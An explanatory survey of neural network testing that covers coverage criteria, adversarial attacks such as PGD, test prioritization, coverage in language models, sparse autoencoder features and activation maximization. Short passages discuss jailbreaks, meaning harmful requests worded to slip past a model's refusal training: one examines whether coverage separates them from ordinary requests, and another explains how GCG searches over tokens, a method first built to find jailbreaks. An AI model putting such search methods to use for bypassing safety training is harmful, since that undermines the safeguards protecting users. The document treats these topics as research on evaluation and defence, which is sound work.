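*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, with PGD, which ignores coverage, on eight image classifiers. Each method generated 1,000 images for each network. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified and the average size of the largest change to any pixel. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

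| Images | Misclassified, DeepHunter | Misclassified, PGD | Largest change, DeepHunter | Largest change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | 84–93% | 100% | 0.96–0.99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.1 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.2 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, three networks | 62–92% | 99.9–100% | 0.68–0.71 | 0.031 |

PGD found more failures on every network except VGG-16, and did so with much smaller changes. Yan, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the changes is a poor basis for comparison. Moving a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, but the digit is still easy to recognize. The CIFAR-10 figures for DeepHunter must also use a different scale, because a pixel with values from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1.

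The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either. DeepHunter also makes different changes from PGD and doesn't use gradients. PGD would probably also beat a version of DeepHunter that ignored coverage, because PGD calculates which changes will cause an error.

In a more informative experiment, they modified a gradient-based attack to limit how much the coverage changed, and it still succeeded almost every time on all eight networks. An input can therefore cause a failure without adding much coverage, as E did in the three-neuron network under k-multisection coverage. A tool that keeps only inputs with new coverage could discard many such inputs before developing them further.

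Yan, Tao and colleagues also raised the coverage of the training data on purpose. They added 2,500 adversarial examples in ten batches, each time choosing those that increased coverage the most, and retrained the network after every batch. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their 11 measures of how well the network resisted attack improved steadily. Across all the networks, the rank correlations between coverage and these measures were between −0.4 and 0.4. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' findings on the relationship between added coverage and robustness.

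### Failures that gradient-based retraining leaves in place

Developers look for failing inputs partly to retrain the network on them. Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained some copies of each network on images from coverage-guided tools and others on PGD images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three SVHN networks.

| Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
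|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| PGD images | −3.9 to −6.1 | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Each kind of retraining helped against its own kind of image and did little or nothing against the other. On SVHN, PGD retraining made the networks worse at classifying coverage-guided images. The results were less consistent elsewhere. PGD retraining slightly improved the digit networks on coverage-guided images, while retraining VGG-16 on coverage-guided images reduced its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to 10%, no better than guessing. Yan, Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the very large changes in the coverage-guided images.

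PGD training creates new adversarial examples throughout training, aimed at the network's current weaknesses, while the coverage-guided images were mixed into the training data before training began. This difference could account for part of the large gain in the last column, but it can't easily explain why PGD training failed to help with the coverage-guided images.

Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones, and that gradient-based retraining does not repair the failures that coverage-driven methods find.

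One possible reason was that DeepHunter can make changes that a gradient-based method can't, because no gradient can be calculated through them. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting the coverage-driven methods to changes that have a gradient, but gradient-based retraining still did not repair the failures.

This result weakens the argument that coverage-driven tools are useless because PGD finds more failures. If the failures were all of one kind, training against PGD should have removed the ones each method finds. A developer who used only PGD would end up with a network that resists PGD but still fails on many of the images that coverage-driven tools find. Comparing the methods by number of failures is misleading here, as comparing by number of crashes was for cxxfilt.

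But the result supports the tools more than neuron coverage. PGD training prepares a network for small changes to individual pixels, and a moderate change in brightness alters nearly every pixel by more than that. A tool that changed brightness at random could find such failures without measuring any neurons. To show that coverage helps, a researcher would have to show that images that raise coverage reveal failures missed by other images altered in the same ways.

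### Attack success as a measure of faults

Most of the experiments above count successful attacks or misclassified images rather than faults. PGD fooled most of the networks on nearly every image, but those failures may reflect little more than a general weakness to small changes. A success rate can't be used to test Pei and colleagues' claim that coverage makes failures more varied. Retraining experiments come closer because they test whether fixing one group of failures also fixes another, but they don't count faults, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do by clustering.

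About 23% of Harel-Canada and colleagues' suites had a success rate of 100%, which a coverage term could not have raised.

All of these networks also process images, and most of them are small. The experiments are good evidence against raising neuron coverage for its own sake in such networks, but much weaker evidence about other networks or about coverage criteria that nobody has tried to raise on purpose.

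### Choosing which images to label

A tester can raise coverage by selecting from existing images instead of altering them, which avoids unnatural inputs. Suppose a company has a million unlabelled photographs, can afford to label a thousand, and wants to label those the network is most likely to get wrong. A coverage-based method repeatedly picks the photograph that adds the most coverage.

The usual alternative is to pick the images about which the network is least certain. A classifier normally turns its outputs into confidences p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. DeepGini, one of the best-known methods, ranks images by

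Gini score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

An image with confidences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.66, so the tester would label the second image first. Even simpler methods use only the highest confidence or the gap between the two highest.

The three-neuron network has only one score, with a cut-off of 0.5, so its least certain inputs are those with scores closest to 0.5. Among inputs A to F, these are D and F, at a distance of 0.1, followed by E at 0.14. A tester who could label only three inputs and chose these would find both failing inputs, D and E. If the tester chose by neuron coverage at a threshold of zero instead, they would start with E, which covers two neurons, and then take B, which covers the third. No remaining input adds coverage, so the tester would pick the last one at random, with a one in four chance of choosing D.

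The same thing happens in larger networks once a few dozen images have covered nearly every neuron at a low threshold.

Comparisons on real networks have also favoured uncertainty. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that DeepGini, an uncertainty-based method, detects wrong predictions more efficiently than random or coverage-based selection. The replicability study *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) checked the earlier findings, and its main result is the one stated in its title.

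Researchers now mostly use neuron coverage as a baseline for comparison. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) includes neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage among the 23 existing techniques it compares, but notes that earlier work has shown structural coverage to be less effective. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) lists coverage as one of five families of methods, alongside surprise, confidence, small changes to the network, and rankings learned from labelled examples.

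Neuron coverage could work better than random selection, as code coverage does for ordinary programs, and still work worse than DeepGini. Testers would then have little reason to use it, because DeepGini needs only the confidences a classifier already produces and no access to its neurons.

Uncertainty scores have weaknesses too. They rank an image last if the network is confidently wrong about it, and the top-ranked images may all fail for the same reason. *AdaStop* (2026) describes methods that address each problem. FAST selects features to reduce overconfidence, and DeepGD combines the Gini score with the geometric diversity measure from Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study.

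## Neuron coverage in language models

Most experiments on neuron coverage have used small image networks, so it is unclear whether the results hold for language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested coverage criteria on transformer language models. To compute coverage for a transformer, a tester has to decide which of its internal values count as neurons, how to combine a neuron's outputs over a whole text, and which criteria are feasible to compute.

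### Which outputs count as neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A transformer updates these lists in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list.

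The attention module contains several heads that work side by side. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to pass on. The module then joins the heads' results into one long list and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W:

attention output = (head 1, head 2, …) × W

Ren and colleagues count four sets of values in each block as neurons: the joined outputs of the attention heads, the attention output, the intermediate activations of the feed-forward network and its final output. They leave out the queries, keys and values because they regard these as steps in the calculation, but suggest that future criteria include them. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts only the output of each attention module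 and each feed-forward network, and reports the two separately.

The intermediate activations are the closest equivalent to the hidden neurons of an image network, because they have just passed through an activation function. The other outputs are weighted sums, which can be negative. As with the hyperbolic tangent, a large negative output affects the model without exceeding the threshold.

Even a threshold of zero is arbitrary for the heads. Reversing the signs of a head's value weights and of the matching weights in W leaves the model's answer to every input unchanged, but the head's neurons that were above zero are now below it.

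### Combining the tokens

A transformer neuron has a separate output for every token. Ren and colleagues average these outputs over the whole input, much as testers of image networks average a filter's outputs over all its positions. Zhou, Li and colleagues use the last token of a request as their reference point. In a model that generates text, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, so the last one reflects the whole request. They also compare coverage after successive tokens of the model's answer.

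*LeCov* (2024) proposes coverage criteria for language models that track neuron activations as the model generates its answer. It argues that older criteria are inadequate because they ignore how activations change over time. One of its criteria counts a neuron as covered if it activates at any generation step, and another requires it to activate at more than a chosen number of steps.

These choices can determine whether a neuron counts as covered. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one token in the middle of a 20-token sentence and zero for the rest. Its average output is 0.5, its maximum is 10, and its output for the last token is zero. At a threshold of 0.75, it counts as covered only if the maximum is used. The average also shrinks as the text gets longer, and would be about 0.08 for 128 tokens.

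### Which criteria are affordable

Zhou, Li and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 requests, or about 650 megabytes per request. They ruled out k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage because these require running the model on its training data, and a language model's training data is far too large for that.

Ren and colleagues used k-multisection and boundary coverage. They fine-tuned existing models for particular tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, which have much smaller training sets. A neuron "outside its usual range" is then outside its range for that task's data, and its activation may have gone much further during the model's original training. They rejected path coverage, for which the computation grows exponentially, as well as top-k and sign-sign coverage, which need more computation than most of the others.

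The tester must also choose thresholds. Zhou, Li and colleagues set theirs by hand for each model, from 0.1 for the small OPT-125M to 50 for Gemma-2-27B, because activation sizes differ so much. Neural Coverage (NLC) needs no threshold, but its values also depend on activation size. On the same 1,500 requests, its value for the attention outputs was about 2,400 for OPT-125M and 89 billion for Gemma-2-27B. Neither measure allows a meaningful comparison between models.

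### Errors compared with harmless noise

Adversarial examples may raise coverage simply because they are altered, so Ren and colleagues also added altered inputs that the model still gets right.

They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made an adversarial set by changing characters or words until the model gave a wrong answer, and a noise set of the same size by making similar changes that did not change its answer. In one example, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" does not affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it wrong.

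The table shows how much adding either the noise set or the adversarial set raised coverage, where full coverage is 1. Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, generate text. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, produce representations of the text they receive, and encoder–decoder models, such as T5, do both.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise, adversarial | Encoder-only: noise, adversarial | Encoder–decoder: noise, adversarial |
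|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019, 0.041 | 0.024, 0.026 | 0.028, 0.030 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 0.038, 0.042 | 0.028, 0.029 | 0.042, 0.044 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.216, 0.221 | 0.193, 0.198 | 0.208, 0.199 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.218, 0.226 | 0.194, 0.201 | 0.206, 0.209 |

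In decoder-only models, noise accounts for about 98% of the rise in boundary coverage that adversarial examples produce. A researcher who had added only the adversarial examples could easily have concluded from the large rise that boundary coverage detects errors. In encoder–decoder models, the noise raised boundary coverage more than the errors did.

Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 is an exception in decoder-only models, where the adversarial set raised it twice as much as the noise did. The difference almost disappears in the other models. Some of the remaining difference may be due to larger alterations, because an attack continues until the model makes a mistake and so may alter a text more than the noise does.

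Ren and colleagues put the average extra coverage from errors at 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results. The lower figure comes from totals of 2.757 for noise and 2.849 for adversarial examples, but the entries in their table add up to about 1.52 and 1.60. Those entries imply an average difference of 0.23 percentage points, so the effect is tiny whichever figure is right.

Paired tests over five runs found a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 33 comparisons. One of the other results, for boundary coverage in encoder–decoder models, looks wrong. The paper reports p = 0.064 for a test of whether errors raise coverage more than noise does, but the test can't give a value that low if errors raised coverage less, as the table shows.

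Much of the boundary coverage may be due to chance, as it may have been for the MNIST test images. The original 5,000 texts already pushed 45% to 50% of neurons past the boundaries. If Ren and colleagues also used about 5,000 texts to set the boundaries, chance alone would give 50% coverage, and another 5,000 ordinary texts would raise this to 67%. The adversarial sets for classification raised boundary coverage to between 62% and 70%.

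At a threshold of 0.25, by contrast, neuron coverage was already complete or nearly complete on the original texts, at 0.966 for Llama-2, 0.991 for T5 and 1.000 for BERT. A tester using this threshold would learn almost nothing from the coverage of further tests.

### Variety and balance

The criteria did better at recognizing varied test suites. Ren and colleagues compared a suite of 5,000 different texts with two suites of altered copies of a small subset, one the same size as the original suite and one larger. They expected the original suite to have the most coverage, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations (combinations of model, criterion and setting) on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarization. The paper gives the combined result as 44 of 56, but the total should be 55.

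This is a better result than Yuan and colleagues found for image networks, where noisy copies raised k-multisection coverage far more than real pictures did. The ranking of the two sets of copies is weak evidence, though, because the larger set should have more coverage simply because of its size. Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption that altered copies make a less diverse suite. NLC had ranked the suites correctly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, but it did so for only one of the three language models on classification tasks. The version of NLC that ignores any input that would lower its value ranked them correctly for two models, but its result depends on the order of the inputs.

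The criteria also tracked class balance in 30 of 33 configurations. Ren and colleagues compared coverage on 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 2,500 from each of two classes. In Llama-2, boundary coverage was 0.313 for the first set, 0.327 for the second and 0.450 for the third, so adding texts from a second class raised coverage much more than adding the same number from the first class.

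This agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that structural coverage rises with the number of classes. However, a tester with labelled texts can count the classes directly, and a tester without labels can count the classes the model predicts. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed variety within a class, such as the use of sarcasm in some reviews.

### Does coverage help generate adversarial inputs?

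Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. Starting from 1,000 texts, it replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had generated 10,000 new inputs. The guided versions kept inputs that raised coverage and changed them further.

| Coverage used as guidance | Adversarial inputs out of 10,000 | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
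| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.56%, which matches the percentage-point difference between the table's first and last rows. In relative terms, the combined guidance found 29% more adversarial inputs. The introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which doesn't match any row. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 percentage points, or 15 inputs, which could easily be chance.

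Ren and colleagues measured performance on translation and summarization with BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.1% with random changes, 7.6% with neuron coverage and 10.7% with all three criteria.

These results favour coverage more than the noise control did but, as with DeepHunter, the comparison lacks a version that keeps inputs at random. Only the guided versions could build up changes over many steps, and when all three criteria are used, an input can qualify to be kept in more ways.

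The comparison also fixes the number of inputs instead of the running time. At the unguided rate, a tester would need about 2,870 more random inputs to find as many adversarial examples as the combined guidance did. Ren and colleagues give no running time for the unguided version, so one can't tell which method would find that many faster. They also didn't group the adversarial inputs by cause, so it is unclear whether the extra 456 include any new faults.

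The models Ren and colleagues tested are old and small compared with those of late 2026. BERT (2018) has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. T5 (2019) has 220 million, and the version of Llama they tested has 7 billion. They found similar patterns in all three, but the models also differ in design, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. The results may not apply to much larger models that hold long conversations or use tools.

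### Ordinary and harmful requests

Zhou, Li and colleagues examined whether coverage separates ordinary requests from jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse them. They used four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary requests and added either 500 paraphrases, 500 plainly harmful requests or 500 jailbreaks.

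Neuron coverage in the attention outputs rose by an average of about 3% with the paraphrases, 6% with the plainly harmful requests and 15% with the jailbreaks. In the feed-forward outputs, it rose by only 3% even with the jailbreaks. The criterion that counts patterns of the most active neurons was much less useful, because nearly every request, even a paraphrase, produced its own pattern in the attention outputs.

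The difference in the attention outputs is real, but it may have little to do with harm. Jailbreaks often have unusual wording, which can activate new neurons by itself. The largest rise, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training, so bypassing such training can't explain it. Zhou, Li and colleagues acknowledge that wording may contribute in such models. A fair control would add harmless requests with equally unusual wording, much as Ren and colleagues added harmless noise.

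Zhou, Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' activations that distinguished ordinary requests from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.6%. Such a classifier could help a developer monitor requests, but it only needs to recognize a known kind of input, whereas a coverage criterion should also help find failures nobody has seen yet.

*RACC* (2026) proposes coverage criteria specifically for safety testing. They measure which harmful concepts a test suite activates inside the model, singly and in combination, and are designed to give no credit for harmless or duplicate requests. This makes sense for checking how varied a safety test is. But because the criteria separate harmful requests from ordinary ones by design, that separation is not evidence that more coverage finds more failures.

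### Features in place of neurons

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure coverage of sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognizable thing, such as Chinese text, whereas a neuron may respond to several.

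The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, trained such autoencoders for seven of them. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team uses features to compare benchmarks, the standard collections of questions for evaluating models. The coverage of a benchmark D is the set of features that at least one of its questions activates:

F(D) = F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(xₙ)

If many questions activate the same features, the benchmark is probably redundant. For example, one question might be about the percentage of thread that is blue, and another about the percentage of socks that are red. They use different words but require the same calculation.

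The number of questions limits this measure too. The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features per layer, and one version allows at most 50 to be active at a time. The team records only the last token of each question, so 1,000 questions could cover at most 50,000 features per layer.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) also treats features as concepts and looks for gaps in both benchmarks and models. This is closer to testing for faults, because the concepts a model handles poorly could suggest what to test next. Whether a test suite that covers more features finds more faults is still a separate question.

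Feature coverage can also reach its maximum quickly. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that a growing set of prompts activated at least once. In several autoencoders for a model's earliest layer, the share passed 99% with roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts. It was lower in deeper layers, which may contain features that activate very rarely or never.

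The strongest result for feature coverage concerns training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage as

coverage = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in a reference collection)

Li, Wu and colleagues use a language model to help choose the features relevant to the task, then generate examples for the missing features and train a model on them. Coverage correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's performance. On one test of following instructions, 2,000 of their examples worked about as well as 300,000 from another method. But data that works well for training may not be good at exposing a model's mistakes, and no published study appears to have tested whether feature coverage predicts the number of faults a test suite finds.

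Measuring coverage over features would solve part of the problem with neurons that represent several things. For the neuron in the earlier example, which outputs v = f₁ − f₂, an autoencoder could learn ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) as separate features. A suite that tested only f₁ would then leave ReLU(−v) uncovered. But an input with equal amounts of f₁ and f₂ still gives v = 0 and activates neither feature, so testing the combination on which the model fails would not increase coverage.

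The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger autoencoders may learn narrower combinations of concepts as well as concepts missing from smaller ones. The same test suite on the same model could therefore have high coverage with one autoencoder and low coverage with another.

According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an autoencoder can't reliably recover a concept that was absent or extremely rare in its training activations. A tester could therefore cover every feature without testing that concept.

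## How activation maximization characterizes an internal unit

Coverage records whether a test suite has activated a neuron or feature, but not what that neuron or feature responds to. Activation maximization investigates this by searching for the input that activates a chosen unit most strongly. The unit can be a neuron, a whole filter, a sparse autoencoder feature or the score for one class. For image networks, the result is a picture, often called a feature visualization.

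The search looks for the input x with the highest value of

a(x) − λ × R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for unnatural inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise or a real input and repeats one step:

x ← x + η × (gradient of the objective with respect to x)

Here η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same step without the penalty and notes that the search may find only a local maximum, an input that activates the unit more strongly than nearby inputs do.

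### A neuron with two inputs

Suppose that a neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. Without any limit on the input, the search would make both numbers larger forever. Suppose instead that the input, treated as an arrow from (0, 0), can have a length of at most 1. The weights (3, 4) form an arrow of length 5, so the activation is

5 × (length of the input) × (cosine of the angle between the input and the weights)

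The activation is largest when the input has length 1 and points in the same direction as the weights. The optimum is therefore (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

Gradient ascent finds the same point. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.4). Scaling this back to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29) and raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80.

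A penalty can replace the limit on length. With R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 2.5, the gradient of the objective is (3 − 5x₁, 4 − 5x₂), which is zero at (0.6, 0.8).

The optimum describes this neuron completely, because multiplying the optimum by the activation it produces gives the neuron's weights, which determine its response to any other input. A neuron deeper in a network has no single set of weights on the input, so its optimum contains much less information about it.

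### From digits to photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used networks trained on handwritten digits or on small patches of photographs, and maximized a neuron's weighted sum of inputs, before the activation function. They started from random pixels and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.

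"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" tried nine random starts and found, surprisingly, that most led to roughly the same pattern for a given neuron. When fed back to the network, each pattern mostly activated the neuron it was made for. The paper concludes that either the starts were consistently lucky or the activation of these neurons tends to have one dominant peak. The images were only 28 or 12 pixels across, so this is weak evidence about larger networks.

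*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, applied the approach to image classifiers. According to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), researchers first used it on the last layer of such networks and later on neurons in every layer.

For a class such as "dog", researchers usually maximize the raw score rather than the final probability. If there are only two classes, lowering the score for "cat" by 3 raises the probability of "dog" as much as raising the score for "dog" by 3. Maximizing the probability could therefore produce an image that is merely unlike a cat.

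Much of the later work tried to make the images easier to recognize. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties. Nguyen and colleagues used an image generator in the search in 2016. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined several remedies in the version that most later studies test.

### Why the images need a penalty

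Without a penalty, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret. Olah and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why, but they think part of the cause is how convolutional networks skip pixels.

A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 in its first three positions. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions, and pixel 4 falls under one. If the filter's weights are all equal and each position counts equally, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5 as at pixel 4. Repeated gradient steps brighten every other pixel more, which produces stripes in a row and a checkerboard in an image.

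Small changes to many pixels also add up. If 10,000 pixels have weights of 0.01 or −0.01, moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by 10, although the change looks like faint static. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, and Olah and colleagues consider them closely related to this static.

One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation. For a row of pixels,

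R(x) = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + …

The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) combines steps that raise the activation with steps that lower this penalty. But the penalty also discourages real edges. Blurring the image after each step has the same drawback, though some filters blur noise while preserving edges.

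Another remedy is to move the image randomly before each step. Suppose four pixels have weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives an activation of 2, but shifting it by one pixel gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and an activation of −2. The average over the two positions is 0, so the search does not favor this pattern. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and changed their size by up to 5%, with new random values at each of 2,560 steps.

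They also represented each image by its frequencies instead of its pixels, which *DORA* (2022) credits with reducing noise. This changes the direction of the steepest step but not the location of the optimum. It is unclear whether this change makes the search faster or leads to different images.

The strongest remedy is to restrict the search to images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues passed the gradient from the target neuron back through the image to the code and changed only the code. The resulting images look much more realistic, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

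This trade-off affects every penalty. A weak penalty allows images that the network would never encounter, and a strong one can add objects that usually appear together in photographs, even if the neuron responds to only one of them.

### Several images for one neuron

More than one input can maximize a neuron's activation. In the three-neuron network from the earlier sections, the highest output score for any valid input is 1, reached at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A search that starts from (0.7, 0.2) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts from (0.2, 0.7) ends at (0, 1). Someone who ran only one search would not learn that swapping the two input numbers leaves the score unchanged.

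Searching for several images at once and rewarding differences between them can reveal this. For images x₁, x₂ and so on, the objective becomes

(sum of their activations) − μ × (sum of the similarities between pairs of images)

The number μ sets how much weight the search gives to variety. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used this kind of search in *Diverse feature visualizations* to find changes to an image that keep a neuron's response high.

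In an example from Olah and colleagues, a single image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of images included some without eyes and one with edges curving the other way, so the neuron was probably responding to the texture of fur. The images for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars, which makes that neuron polysemantic. Rewarding variety can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because they make the images differ.

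Searching a dataset for the most activating images doesn't guarantee variety either. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that the top nine images, a common choice, may show only one of several things a neuron responds to.

### Searching over text

Gradient steps can make small changes to an image's pixels, but they don't work directly on text because tokens are discrete. A step would turn a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, into a list that belongs to no token. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

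Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find jailbreaks, uses the gradient to suggest replacements. If the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding e is g, replacing the token by one with embedding e′ should change the activation by about

g · (e′ − e)

GCG picks a position at random, samples replacements from those with the best estimates, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best one. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and tokens can be far apart. If g is (2, 1) and the current token is at (1, 0), the estimate is 0.7 for a nearby token at (1.2, 0.3) and 1 for a distant one at (−1, 5), but the second estimate is much less reliable.

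Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well these estimates work. They found that replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the top ranks contained more of the largest gains. Different runs often ended in different places, unlike in Erhan and colleagues' image searches. Even from the same starting prompt, final activations typically varied by 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset.

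ADAPT therefore first runs several separate searches that build prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves the prompts by replacing tokens. Cardoso and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. EPO is a variant of GCG that also rewards fluent text, and BEAST only adds likely tokens.

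A penalty for improbable text may be less necessary for GCG than smoothness is for images, even though many of the prompts that GCG finds are gibberish. When Cardoso and colleagues added such a penalty, stronger versions lowered the activations, and a moderate one didn't make the prompts significantly easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features. They also saw dataset examples and gave the top score only to prompts that matched these examples, so a prompt that revealed something new about a feature could have scored lower.

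In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that EPO beat GCG 92% of the time on 205 features from two language models, whereas in Cardoso and colleagues' study GCG beat EPO on 63% of features. Different rules of comparison probably explain much of this discrepancy. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within a range of fluency typical of human writing, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations whether or not the text made sense.

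EPO's prompts also activated 95% of the features more strongly than the most activating examples from a training corpus did. For one feature, the corpus examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it more. For another, which responds mostly to the number "1", the published description was misleading. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the descriptions and examples beat the corpus examples on only 17% of features.

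### What one maximizing input establishes

Anyone can run the network on an input found by a search and confirm how strongly that input activates the unit. Another input might still activate the unit more strongly, as the gaps between the text methods show.

Activation maximization also doesn't directly show which inputs produce ordinary activations. For the neuron with weights (3, 4), the inputs (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28) both give an activation of 4, or 80% of the maximum, although they point in very different directions. For a linear neuron, one can work out such inputs from the optimum. For a deeper neuron, moderately activating inputs may have nothing in common with the most activating one, and the network will usually encounter many more of these moderate inputs.

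The input also does not show how the neuron affects the network's answer. A neuron's activation depends only on the layers before it, so setting all its outgoing weights to zero would remove its influence without changing its visualization. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this gap in earlier work on feature visualization and combines the images with other methods to fill it.

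### Can people predict a neuron's response from the images?

A person who has seen an informative visualization should be able to predict which other images will activate the same unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with Inception V1, a large image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated a filter and nine that activated it least. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the filter more.

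| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of each kind, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine of each kind, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating image, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more in every condition. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay participants. Participants did slightly better on filters chosen for their clear visualizations than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

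The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the filter's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The results therefore don't show how well people would do with more typical activations.

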